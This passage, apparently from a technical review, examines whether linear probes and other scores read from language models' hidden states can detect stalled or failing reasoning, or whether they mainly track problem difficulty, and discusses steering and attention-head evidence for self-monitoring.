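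Zhang and colleagues tested the probe in practice by stopping the Llama model's traces on MATH at the first answer the probe rated above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and the model wrote 24% fewer. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to 5 percentage points less accurate for a similar number of tokens.

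These results show that a probe trained with labels can recognize many finished traces. They are much weaker evidence that it can recognize stuck ones, because Zhang and colleagues discarded every trace longer than 30,000 tokens. This removed the traces most likely to contain a long stall from both training and testing.

### Comparing a trace with two labeled averages

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, replaced the trained probe with a simpler comparison. For each layer, they subtract the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the one at the end, which gives a change Δ. They average Δ over 10,000 correct traces and over 10,000 incorrect ones. A new trace counts as correct if its own Δ is closer to the average for correct traces, using the distance

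d(A, B) = (1/L) · Σ |a(l) − b(l)|

where a(l) and b(l) are the changes at layer l, and L is the number of layers. Liang and colleagues call the method training-free because it involves no gradual adjustment of weights, but it uses 20,000 correctness labels. It also needs the end of the reasoning, so it cannot detect a stall while the model is still writing.

The accuracy figures should be compared with the share of traces that were right. On AIME 2024, CLUE classified 80.9% of a 1.5-billion-weight model's traces correctly. Only 45% of those traces were right, so always predicting "wrong" would have scored 55%. For a 4-billion-weight model, CLUE's accuracy was 81.1%, but always predicting "right" would have done nearly as well, at 79.2%. On a broader set of questions from physics, law, finance and the humanities, CLUE reached 60.4% for the smaller model. The paper lists 1,263 and 2,737 solutions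 for that test. If these are the numbers of right and wrong solutions, always predicting "wrong" would have scored 68%.

Liang and colleagues also ranked 64 traces for each problem by their distance from the average for correct traces. This test is harder in one respect, because it compares traces from the same problem. With the smaller model on AIME 2024, a majority vote among the 16 closest traces was right on 21 of 30 problems (70.0%), compared with 17 (56.7%) for a vote among all 64. With the larger model on GPQA, the single closest trace was right 52.5% of the time, slightly less often than an average trace (55.2%).

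The ranking helped more with models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, than with models trained to imitate written solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest that imitation gives a model no examples of failure, so its hidden states don't separate right from wrong. But Zhang and colleagues successfully probed six models, five of which had also learned by imitation. The information may be present in both kinds of model, and CLUE may miss it because its distance measure weights every direction equally. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, limits the method to tasks where success can be checked reliably.

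### Locating the step that went wrong

A monitor that could find the moment an attempt failed would be more useful than one that only judges the result. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, using 144,000 traces from each. They called an incorrect trace a *near miss* if its chance of success was still above 10% at the last point they tested. In other traces, the chance fell below 10% at some step and never recovered, which makes that step fatal. The rest had no real chance from the start.

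Subhnil and colleagues first trained a probe on the hidden states to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Even with labels, the probe gained only 0.03 to 0.04 over the text classifier, less than the 0.05 minimum they had set before the experiment for crediting the hidden states.

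The probe also misjudged some kinds of incorrect trace more often than others. At the end of the 8-billion-weight model's incorrect traces, it gave 81% of those with a fatal step at least a 50% chance of being right, but only 47% of the near misses. This probe was therefore worse at catching a model that makes an error and then reasons smoothly from it than one that could still have succeeded. However, a second probe, trained on the same hidden states with different labels and settings, tended to score fatal-step traces lower than near misses. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of artificial arithmetic problems, also found that a direction for one definition of correctness may fail for another. What a probe reads as "correctness" therefore depends on how correctness was defined in its training labels.

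Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on complete traces to find the fatal step itself, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the fatal one. They compared the probe with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace, since half of the fatal steps in the smaller model's traces came after the 70% mark. The probe scored 46.3% on average and the rule 46.9%, and the rule did at least as well as the probe in all ten runs.

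An average of several probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training settings, so the hidden states may hold a little information about where a trace failed. The labels are based on rough estimates of V, which limits what any probe could achieve. For about half of the traces, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

In the same experiments, Subhnil and colleagues tried to read V directly. They trained a probe on the share of continuations that succeeded from each point, using only traces that had a chance at the start. The probe's average error was larger than the error from predicting zero everywhere. Predicting zero is hard to beat if most of the true values are zero, but the result still doesn't support the idea that a probe can follow the chance of success from step to step.

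### Predicting whether a trace will end

The most direct test of stalling labels each trace from its text, by whether the model ever stops reasoning. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. In the first run, 113 traces ended on their own, and 96.5% of those were correct. The other 87 reached the limit, and 11.5% of those were correct.

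Oladri and colleagues then repeated the run, recorded hidden states early in each trace, and trained linear probes to predict whether the trace would end. At token 150, the best of the 28 layers was layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.608 ± 0.080 (the spread across five test groups). They also trained a classifier on seven features of the output, including the entropy of the next-token probabilities, the share of repeated word sequences and the token count. Its AUROC was between 0.533 and 0.595 at nine points from token 50 to token 300. A probe on layer 16 had a higher AUROC at eight of the nine points, and its average over all nine was 0.035 higher. If the two methods performed equally well, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.063).

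The evidence that the hidden states contain any forecast is weak. Oladri and colleagues replaced each AUROC below 0.5 with a value the same distance above it, and reported the best of 28 layers. With 124 traces that ended and 76 that didn't, the standard error for a useless probe is about 0.04. If the probes on all 28 layers were useless and independent, the best would typically reach about 0.59 after the same replacement. Neighboring layers are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but the reported 0.608 is not far above it.

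The result also leaves open whether a stall is visible in the hidden states. Token 150 is only 1.5% of the way to the limit, and many of these traces had probably not stalled yet. Whether they would stall may have depended on later steps. Each probe also had 3,584 weights and only about 160 training traces, so a larger experiment might find a signal that this one missed. Another limitation is greedy decoding, which makes loops more common. Some of the traces that reached the limit might also have finished if given more tokens.

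A much simpler predictor, which uses only the problem's number and none of the trace, does better than the probe. AIME problems are numbered from 1 to 15 and generally get harder. In the first run, 41 of the 87 traces that reached the limit were on problems 11 to 15, compared with 18 of the 113 that ended. Predicting failure for those five problems and success for the rest gives an AUROC of about 0.66.

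## Whether the signal tracks the attempt or the difficulty of the problem

A problem's number on the AIME, where later problems are generally harder, predicted which traces would run out of tokens better than Oladri and colleagues' probe did. A similar objection applies to most of the evidence so far. Models get hard problems wrong more often, so a score can predict success by reflecting the problem's difficulty rather than how the current attempt is going.

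A score that tracks only the difficulty of the problem can help decide which problems to send to a larger model, but it can't detect a stall. Progress is a change in V, the chance of success, during a trace, and the difficulty of the problem stays the same throughout. The score also can't help decide whether to drop one attempt and begin another, because both attempts face the same problem.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) illustrates this with two problems and ten attempts at each. On the easy problem nine attempts are right, and on the hard one only one is. A score gives 1 to every attempt at the easy problem and 0 to every attempt at the hard one. With ten right attempts and ten wrong ones, there are 100 pairs to rank:

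| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Pairs | Credit for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | 1 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | ½ (tie) |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | ½ (tie) |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The credits add up to 90, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each problem, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

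### Splitting the AUROC

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, turns this into a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ · (within-problem AUROC) + (1 − λ) · (between-problem AUROC)

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, which is 18/100 in the example. The score ranks the right attempt above the wrong one in 81 of the 82 pairs that mix the two problems, so the between-problem AUROC is 0.988. The within-problem AUROC is 0.5, so the overall AUROC is again 0.18 · 0.5 + 0.82 · 0.988 = 0.90.

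In real experiments, λ is usually very small. If every problem has the same number of attempts, λ is at most one divided by the number of problems, and it reaches that value only if the success rate is the same on every problem. With 100 problems, λ is at most 0.01, so raising the within-problem AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would raise the pooled AUROC by at most 0.005. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero because the pooled AUROC includes no within-problem comparisons.

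To test whether the score tracks the attempt or the difficulty of the problem, an experiment with many attempts at each problem can measure the within-problem AUROC directly. If there is only one attempt per problem, the experiment can only compare the score with a baseline that uses the question alone, and measure how much the score adds to it.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses confidence scores to weight the votes of several answers to one question. A score that separates easy questions from hard ones but is the same for every answer to a question doesn't change the vote. The paper therefore measures how often the right answer gets more confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. This measure correctly ranked the confidence methods by how useful they were for voting, but standard measures of confidence did not.

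### How much a probe can predict before the model starts

A score computed before the attempt begins is the clearest example of a score that contains no information about the attempt. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which does not write a long chain of thought first. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first program would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881.

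That hidden state is identical for every attempt at a task, so the probe's within-problem AUROC has to be 0.5. The probe can only pick up information about the task and how well this model handles such tasks. Yet its overall AUROC of 0.881 is higher than most figures for probes that read part of a trace, including those Zhang and colleagues report for their Llama model. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result shows that a probe can reach a high AUROC before the model has done any reasoning.

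Di Cicco checked whether the probe was only picking up prompt length, which alone had an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.842. This correction removes only one sign of difficulty. The tasks were also rated easy, medium or hard, and a baseline using those ratings would have been more informative than one using length.

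A probe on the last prompt token is a good baseline for any probe that reads the trace. If the later probe adds no predictive power to this baseline, the trace has contributed nothing that the probe can use.

### A difficulty score that ignores the trace

In a much larger test, Bulut measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is right, using 192,315 published DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 mathematics problems. Each solution's score is the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right. The score uses neither the text of the solution nor the question, and for 92% of the problems it is based on only one other attempt. Its AUROC was 0.873. If every problem had exactly two attempts, this AUROC would mean that the other attempt was right about 75 percentage points more often when the solution was right than when it was wrong.

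On GPQA the same kind of score did even better. With 256 answers by Llama-3.3-70B to each of 64 questions, its AUROC was 0.917.

Bulut notes that the difficulty score's 0.873 falls within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported in studies of hidden-state probes. Difficulty could therefore produce such figures, but the overlap doesn't show that it did, because how well difficulty predicts success depends on the mix of problems, and each study used a different mix. The score also requires correctness labels for the other attempts, so it is useful for comparison but isn't a label-free method.

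Bulut also tested, under rules fixed in advance, whether measurements from the start of a trace improve predictions of the final result. The test used two small models, Google's Gemma-4 E4B and Mistral's Ministral-3 3B, on problems from the MATH benchmark. The baseline used the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, five simple counts from the problem's text and the identity of the model. Bulut then added fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the trace, including the entropy of the next-token probabilities and the size and movement of the hidden states.

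With the extra measurements, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, a difference of 0.026 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.054 to +0.167. The interval is wide because the test set had only 17 problems and 33 traces, and it is consistent with either no benefit or a moderate one. For Gemma-4, the baseline already ranked all 16 test traces perfectly, so the AUROC could not improve. For Ministral-3, it rose from 0.69 to 0.76 on 17 traces. Bulut interprets the result as a failure to detect a gain, and the test is too small to support a stronger conclusion.

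### An early signal that disappears within problems

The better evidence comes from an attempt to reproduce a published result. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained linear probes to predict success from hidden states at the start of Qwen3-8B's traces on 1,500 MATH problems, with one trace per problem. After four tokens, roughly the length of "Okay, let me see", the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84. Predictions from the entropy and length of the text so far never exceeded 0.59. David concluded that the model assesses its own chance of success within a few tokens.

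Half of the problems came from the two easiest levels of MATH, where the model solved 85.1%, and half came from the two hardest, where it solved 32.1%. A score that depended only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77, because 73% of the correct traces were on easy problems, compared with 18% of the incorrect ones. Most of the improvement from chance (0.5) to 0.84 could therefore come from whether the problem was easy or hard.

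David also reported separate results for the easy and hard halves of the problems, with an AUROC after four tokens of 0.77 on the easy half and 0.72 on the hard half. Splitting the problems this way removes the largest difference in difficulty, but problems within each half still vary in difficulty. Each trace was also limited to 512 tokens, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been unfinished.

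To test the probe among attempts at the same problem, Bulut used a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems, written by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut ran the texts through a compressed copy of the model to recover approximate hidden states, then trained the same kind of probe on them. The pooled figures below use eight attempts at every problem, and the within-problem figures use all 256 attempts at the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers.

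| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the pooled figure matches David's, but the within-problem figure is at chance, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. With 5,632 traces, this test is far more precise than the one on the two small models. It rules out anything more than a slight average advantage over chance for this probe at this point.

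The pooled AUROC also drops almost to chance by token 16. Bulut suggests that the first few hidden states still carry some information from the prompt, which fades as the model writes. But in David's experiment the AUROC stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens, so the rebuilt probe reproduces David's result at the start of the trace but not later. The difference in model or token limit might explain this. The later part of David's result will remain unexplained until someone runs the same setup with many attempts per problem.

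### The signal that remained

Training a probe on many problems together strongly favors learning difficulty, so the probe could miss a weaker signal about the attempt. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state from the hidden states of all attempts at it and trained a new probe on the remainder. The subtraction needs no labels, but the probe is still trained on correctness. The new probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. The signal at token 32 is small, but its interval, from 0.522 to 0.588, is above the chance level of 0.5.

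Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. On three of them, the probes separated right from wrong attempts after only four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong attempts. In the first two, the wrong attempts were four to six times shorter than the right ones, because the model sometimes answered without working through the problem. In the third, the lengths were similar, so the attempts may have differed in content from the start. But the third probe's 0.78 is weak evidence, because the best of the 22 probes sometimes reached 0.76 by chance when Bulut shuffled the labels.

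Within-problem AUROC may be low early in a trace because the result still depends on random draws that haven't happened yet, even if the hidden states are informative. Suppose that after 32 tokens, half of the attempts at a problem have a 60% chance of success and the other half have a 40% chance. Even a perfect reading of V would have an AUROC of only 0.60. If all attempts still have the same chance, no predictor can do better than 0.5. Bulut's results are consistent with most attempts at a problem still having about the same chance of success after a few hundred tokens.

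### Later in the trace

If attempts separate gradually, the within-problem signal should grow as the model writes. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 4 to 8 billion weights on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a set of logic puzzles, with 32 traces per question. It first trained ordinary correctness probes on hidden states from about 15% of the way through each trace.

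When only attempts at the same question were compared, the average AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.55 on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.72 to 0.52 on the logic puzzles. The one clear exception was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose AUROC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62 on GSM8K. Its AUROC fell to 0.51 on both of the other benchmarks, so reasoning training doesn't explain the exception by itself.

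In a related test on GSM8K, He and colleagues cut traces off at various points and had two of the models answer immediately, 128 times at each point. Near the start, almost none of the answers were right, even though a probe could already predict whether the full trace would succeed. The probe's accuracy fell and then rose as the trace went on. This is consistent with an early signal about the question that fades, followed by a later signal about the solution.

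They then trained probes only on comparisons between right and wrong traces for the same question. Because traces vary in length, they divided each one into K phases and assigned step j of a trace with L steps to phase

b = 1 + round((j − 1)(K − 1) / (L − 1))

With five phases, step 5 of a nine-step trace falls in phase 3. For each pair of hidden states from the same question and phase, the probe's score s should be higher for the right trace, and training reduces

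loss = −log σ(s(right) − s(wrong))

The subtraction cancels anything that adds the same amount to the score of every trace for a question, so detecting hard questions does not help the probe.

In the last phase, these probes had within-question AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.94, averaging 0.80 over the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Part of the improvement comes from probing later in the reasoning, since ordinary probes averaged 0.57 a quarter of the way through and 0.72 just before the answer.

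These are the best within-problem results for any hidden-state probe covered here, but they are of limited use for detecting a stall. At the end of the last step, the text already contains nearly the whole solution, so the probe may be scoring a finished answer. The phases also depend on the total number of steps, which is unknown until the model finishes writing. The method also needs correctness labels and questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

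### Two answers to the same question

One study, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), does find a sizable early signal within questions. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion weights that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The questions were artificial logic problems in which the model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

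On the first set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the chosen tokens. But proof depth and prompt length together reached 0.686. Kirin therefore built a second set of 1,164 harder questions and included six facts about each question in the baseline. On this set, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the interval for the increase, from −0.006 to +0.109, just includes zero.

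The probe usually scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question, even though the pooled figures make it look like another signal that mostly reflects difficulty. It did so in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The share was 71% over all 237 available pairs and 68% on the first set.

Kirin found that the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one in 78% of the 237 pairs. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. It seems to detect that the model is about to answer too soon, which is close to what Bulut found in two of the three problems with a visible early signal. Answering too soon is almost the opposite of stalling, so neither result suggests that hidden states reveal a stall.

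The text contained much of the same information. A simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, slightly more than the probe. Kirin also repeated the within-question test on GSM8K, where the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and on another version of the Ouro model, where it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly. Both intervals include chance.

### Why the studies disagree

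The table compares the main results. The figures for He and colleagues are averages over all their models and benchmarks.

| Study | Model | Where the probe reads | Pooled | Within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B | First 4 tokens | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| He and colleagues | Four models, 4B to 8B | 15% of the way through | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| He and colleagues, same-question training | Same four models | Last phase | – | 0.80 |
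| Kirin, logic | Looped, 2.6B | First 48 tokens | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Kirin, GSM8K | Looped, 2.6B | First 96 tokens | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Much of the difference between Kirin's and Bulut's results is explained by how far into the answer each probe was applied. Kirin limited answers on the logic task to 448 tokens, so the first 48 are at least a tenth of the whole. Bulut's traces could run to 32,000 tokens, and even token 512 is less than 2% of that limit. Kirin's probe also averages over everything written so far, while Bulut's covers only the last four tokens and could miss a difference that appeared earlier.

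The task seems to matter more than the looped architecture, since the same model showed no clear within-question signal on GSM8K. On the logic problems, wrong answers tended to come early, and a probe could detect signs of that. On GSM8K, when the model answered barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement over pooled results. David compared the probe with entropy and length, which are weak guides to difficulty, and found a large advantage. Kirin found an advantage of 0.153 on the second set when the baseline used only token probabilities, and about a third of that once the baseline included facts about the question. When the hidden state at the last prompt token was added to that stronger baseline, the probe still gave an increase of 0.049, this time with an interval above zero (0.008 to 0.089). The first 48 tokens therefore contain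 a little information that the prompt does not.

### Which of the earlier evidence holds up

Problem difficulty is least likely to explain the results on detecting a loop already under way, because the detector score of Xie and colleagues rose during a single trace, while the difficulty of the problem stayed the same. Difficulty could matter more in forecasting loops, since Pipis and colleagues found that loops can be more common on hard problems. A forecast could therefore do fairly well from difficulty alone, and nobody has tested one by comparing attempts at the same problem.

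Comparisons between different points of the same trace also hold difficulty fixed. Xu and colleagues found that trial answers became much more accurate after their entropy fell, which a fixed property of the problem can't explain. But trial answers also improve just because the model has written more. Subhnil and colleagues controlled for position as well. In traces from their 8-billion-weight model that contained a fatal step, their correctness probe gave a lower score at that step than at other steps at similar positions in the same trace. They detected no difference with the 4-billion-weight model, but they had only about a tenth as many such traces. The 8-billion-weight result is direct evidence of a signal about the attempt, though the signal was too weak to locate the fatal step reliably.

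No one has properly tested whether the geometric scores track the attempt or the difficulty of the problem. On the 198 GPQA questions that Vilas and colleagues used, λ, the share of compared pairs that come from the same question, is at most about 0.005, so their pooled AUROC almost entirely reflects comparisons between different questions. Furuya and Tanimura averaged their StALT results over five runs. If they computed a separate AUROC for each run, λ is zero. They also checked their results within groups of similar length, but this doesn't rule out an effect of difficulty, because two problems can take equally long and still differ in difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues' correction of directness for length doesn't rule it out either, for the same reason.

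An experiment by Vilas and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that their scores track the attempt and not just the difficulty of the problem. They stopped five traces of the same problem after 2,000 tokens, and a classifier used the scores so far to choose one trace to finish. If the scores reflected only the problem, they would be nearly the same for all five traces, so the choice would be close to random and would normally do worse than a majority vote. The chosen trace did better than a majority vote over all five in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The gains were small, amounting to one or two problems on AIME, and the classifier had learned from correctness labels, but the result is still hard to explain by difficulty alone.

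Liang and colleagues also ranked traces for the same problem, with mixed results. The stagnation flag in UPAIR separated right from wrong traces within each benchmark, but each benchmark contains both easy and hard problems, so the flag could be tracking difficulty. Yan and colleagues did not report how often the flag was right among attempts at the same problem.

Bulut predicts that the reported advantage of Zhang and colleagues' intermediate-answer probes will shrink substantially when the probes are compared with a question-only baseline and evaluated within individual problems. Part of this prediction could be tested on existing data, because some traces in the study contain both wrong and right intermediate answers. The test would have to compare answers at similar positions in the trace, since later answers are more likely to be right whatever the hidden states contain.

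## Whether the model itself uses the signal

Even if Zhang and colleagues' probes track the attempt and not just the difficulty of the problem, they would only show that an observer can read correctness from a model's hidden states. The model computes each new token from those states, but its later layers may not use the direction that a probe reads. For example, a hidden state has to represent the symbols in a problem. If a model fails more often on integrals than on sums, a probe can predict failure from the direction that marks integrals, even if the model doesn't use that direction to judge whether it will fail.

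Three kinds of evidence bear on whether a model uses such a signal. In an *intervention*, researchers change the signal and check whether the model's behavior changes to match, for instance whether it rechecks its work more often. A *self-report* test checks whether what the model writes about its own success agrees with the signal. A *self-prediction* test checks whether a model predicts its own success better than another model can, which would suggest it has information the other model lacks. Only interventions directly test whether the model uses the signal. A self-report can be accurate because the model has read its own text, as any other reader could, and an advantage in self-prediction could come from private information that never affects the model's reasoning.

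### An early error signal and four attempts to exploit it

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models detect their own errors but can't use what they detect. They trained a linear probe on hidden states from 100 MATH-500 problems and tested it on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary model prompted to reason step by step, the probe used the hidden state at the last token to predict whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC was 0.82 for agreement among five sampled answers, 0.72 for CCS and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. One of the nine models was a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and its probe reached 0.85.

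The probes may have detected cut-off outputs as well as reasoning errors. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the training problems, while the 3-billion-weight version solved 53%. This is hard to explain unless many of the larger model's outputs were cut off or misgraded. A probe on the last token could easily recognize a cut-off output.

The claim that the signal appears early is based on 89 traces from Qwen2.5-3B. The hidden state had an AUROC of 0.79 after the first reasoning step and 0.80 at the end, while a classifier based on the words of the first step reached only 0.59. Yuan and colleagues describe the difference as concealment, because the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones.

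This comparison is uneven because the hidden state after the first step depends on both the problem and the step, while the text classifier gets only the step. The gap could therefore come from information about the problem's difficulty, which Di Cicco's probe picked up. A fairer baseline would give the classifier the problem too.

To control for problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems had both right and wrong traces. The probe's average error score was 0.48 for the wrong traces and 0.28 for the right ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The difference was between 0.13 and 0.69 standard deviations for three other ordinary models. For the reasoning model, the right traces had higher error scores than the wrong ones,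 by 0.30 standard deviations, but with only 14 problems this could easily be chance. The check appears to use complete traces, so it doesn't show that the first step separates right attempts from wrong ones.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to raise accuracy in four ways. The table gives a representative result for each.

| Change | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the error direction | 53% → 55% | 60% → 61% |
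| Choosing one of 12 traces by probe score instead of at random | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Having the model revise only its wrong answers | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Blending in half of a hidden state from a correct trace | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

To remove the error direction, they replaced each hidden state h with

h′ = h − α · (h · ŵ) · ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. The component of h along ŵ becomes (1 − α) times its old value, so α = 1 removes it and α = 2 reverses it. No value of α raised accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. Removing the component might not help even if the model does use it, because its typical value in correct traces need not be zero.

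Using the probe to choose among 12 traces tests the probe more than the model. At least one of the 12 traces was right for 88% of the problems with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one, and a majority vote was right for 75% with both. A probe that could tell right from wrong attempts at the same problem should therefore have beaten random choice by a wide margin. This probe did not, which suggests that its AUROC of 0.95 comes largely from differences between problems.

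The revision test mostly measures whether the model can solve a problem on a second try. Even when Yuan and colleagues used the true answers to decide which of the model's answers to revise, accuracy rose by only one point.

The collapse after blending is also hard to interpret. A hidden state represents the current word, the equation in progress and much else, and averaging the states of two different traces garbles all of it. In the smaller model, replacing the state completely left 35% of the answers correct, more than an equal blend of the two states did. In the same test, subtracting only the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. But all the percentages for that model are consistent with a test of 15 traces, in which case the improvement came from only two of them.

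Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. Their experiments show that editing the signal is not an easy way to raise accuracy, but they don't rule out that the model uses it. A model could respond to an error signal by checking its work and still fail to find the mistake. Testing whether the model uses the signal therefore requires measuring whether editing it changes how much the model doubts and checks its work.

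### Confidence and the decision to stop

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this on short factual answers in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions without a chain of thought, then saw each answer again and judged whether it was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer achieved an AUROC of 0.96 in predicting which ones the model would reject. The best combination of token probabilities and stated confidence reached 0.72.

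Kumaran and colleagues also corrupted the model's internal information about the answer, which impaired its ability to detect errors. Restoring the hidden state at the line break brought that ability back, so the model uses the information there when asked to check an answer. But the experiment included no reasoning trace, so it doesn't test whether a model monitors its progress.

The best evidence that a model uses the signal within a trace comes from three reasoning models with 32 billion weights. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) looked at each point where a model proposes an answer and could stop. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, but about 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer. When a trace continued after a proposal, the next word was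 a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" at least half of the time.

At each proposal, Cheng and colleagues had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings:

v = average h (high confidence) − average h (low confidence)

The ratings come from the model itself, so computing v needs no correctness labels. Adding v right after a proposal lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. Adding v continuously from a proposal in the middle of a trace led the model to make about four fewer proposals and write about 1,300 fewer tokens. Subtracting it led to nearly five more proposals and about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little either way.

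Cheng and colleagues also built a second direction from the difference between final and earlier proposals. It controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction v, but moved the confidence ratings by at most 0.6 points, while v moved them by 0.9 to 5.2. The confidence direction therefore affects both the confidence the model reports and whether it goes on, as one would expect if a shared internal state drives both.

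The link is much weaker in unmodified traces. Within a trace, the rank correlation between the confidence rating and stopping was 0.22, out of a possible maximum of about 0.57. Other things evidently affect when a model stops, and confidence is also not the same as progress.

### Attention heads that recognize a solution

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced self-checking to particular parts of a model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another and marks each failure "(not 28)". When it reaches 40 × 14 / 20, it writes "(this works)" and stops.

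A linear probe on the hidden state just before the verdict was more than 90% accurate in most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states could make the model announce a solution it hadn't found or reject one it had found. The signal the probe detects therefore affects the verdict. In contrast, similar edits using the error direction in Yuan and colleagues' experiments had little effect.

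The comparison with the target depends on *attention heads*, the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the model's 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number when the model had reached a solution. When they switched these heads off in 300 cases where the model had originally found and recognized a solution, it almost always marked the correct solution as wrong and kept searching. Switching off just three heads in one layer had nearly the same effect.

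The experiment shows that the model uses the check to decide when to stop, and that damaging the check makes it continue endlessly when it has no need to. But the puzzle gives the target in advance, so the check only has to compare two numbers in the text, and most problems don't come with a target. The result was also less clear in a general reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Even with 351 attention heads switched off, it usually marked a solution as wrong at first but then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads are one part of a larger checking mechanism.

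### Recovery from steering

A model can also detect that its text has gone off topic without being trained to check itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, to explain everyday and technical subjects while they pushed its hidden states toward an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked about calculating probability and steered the model toward body positions. It began to explain standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering was still active.

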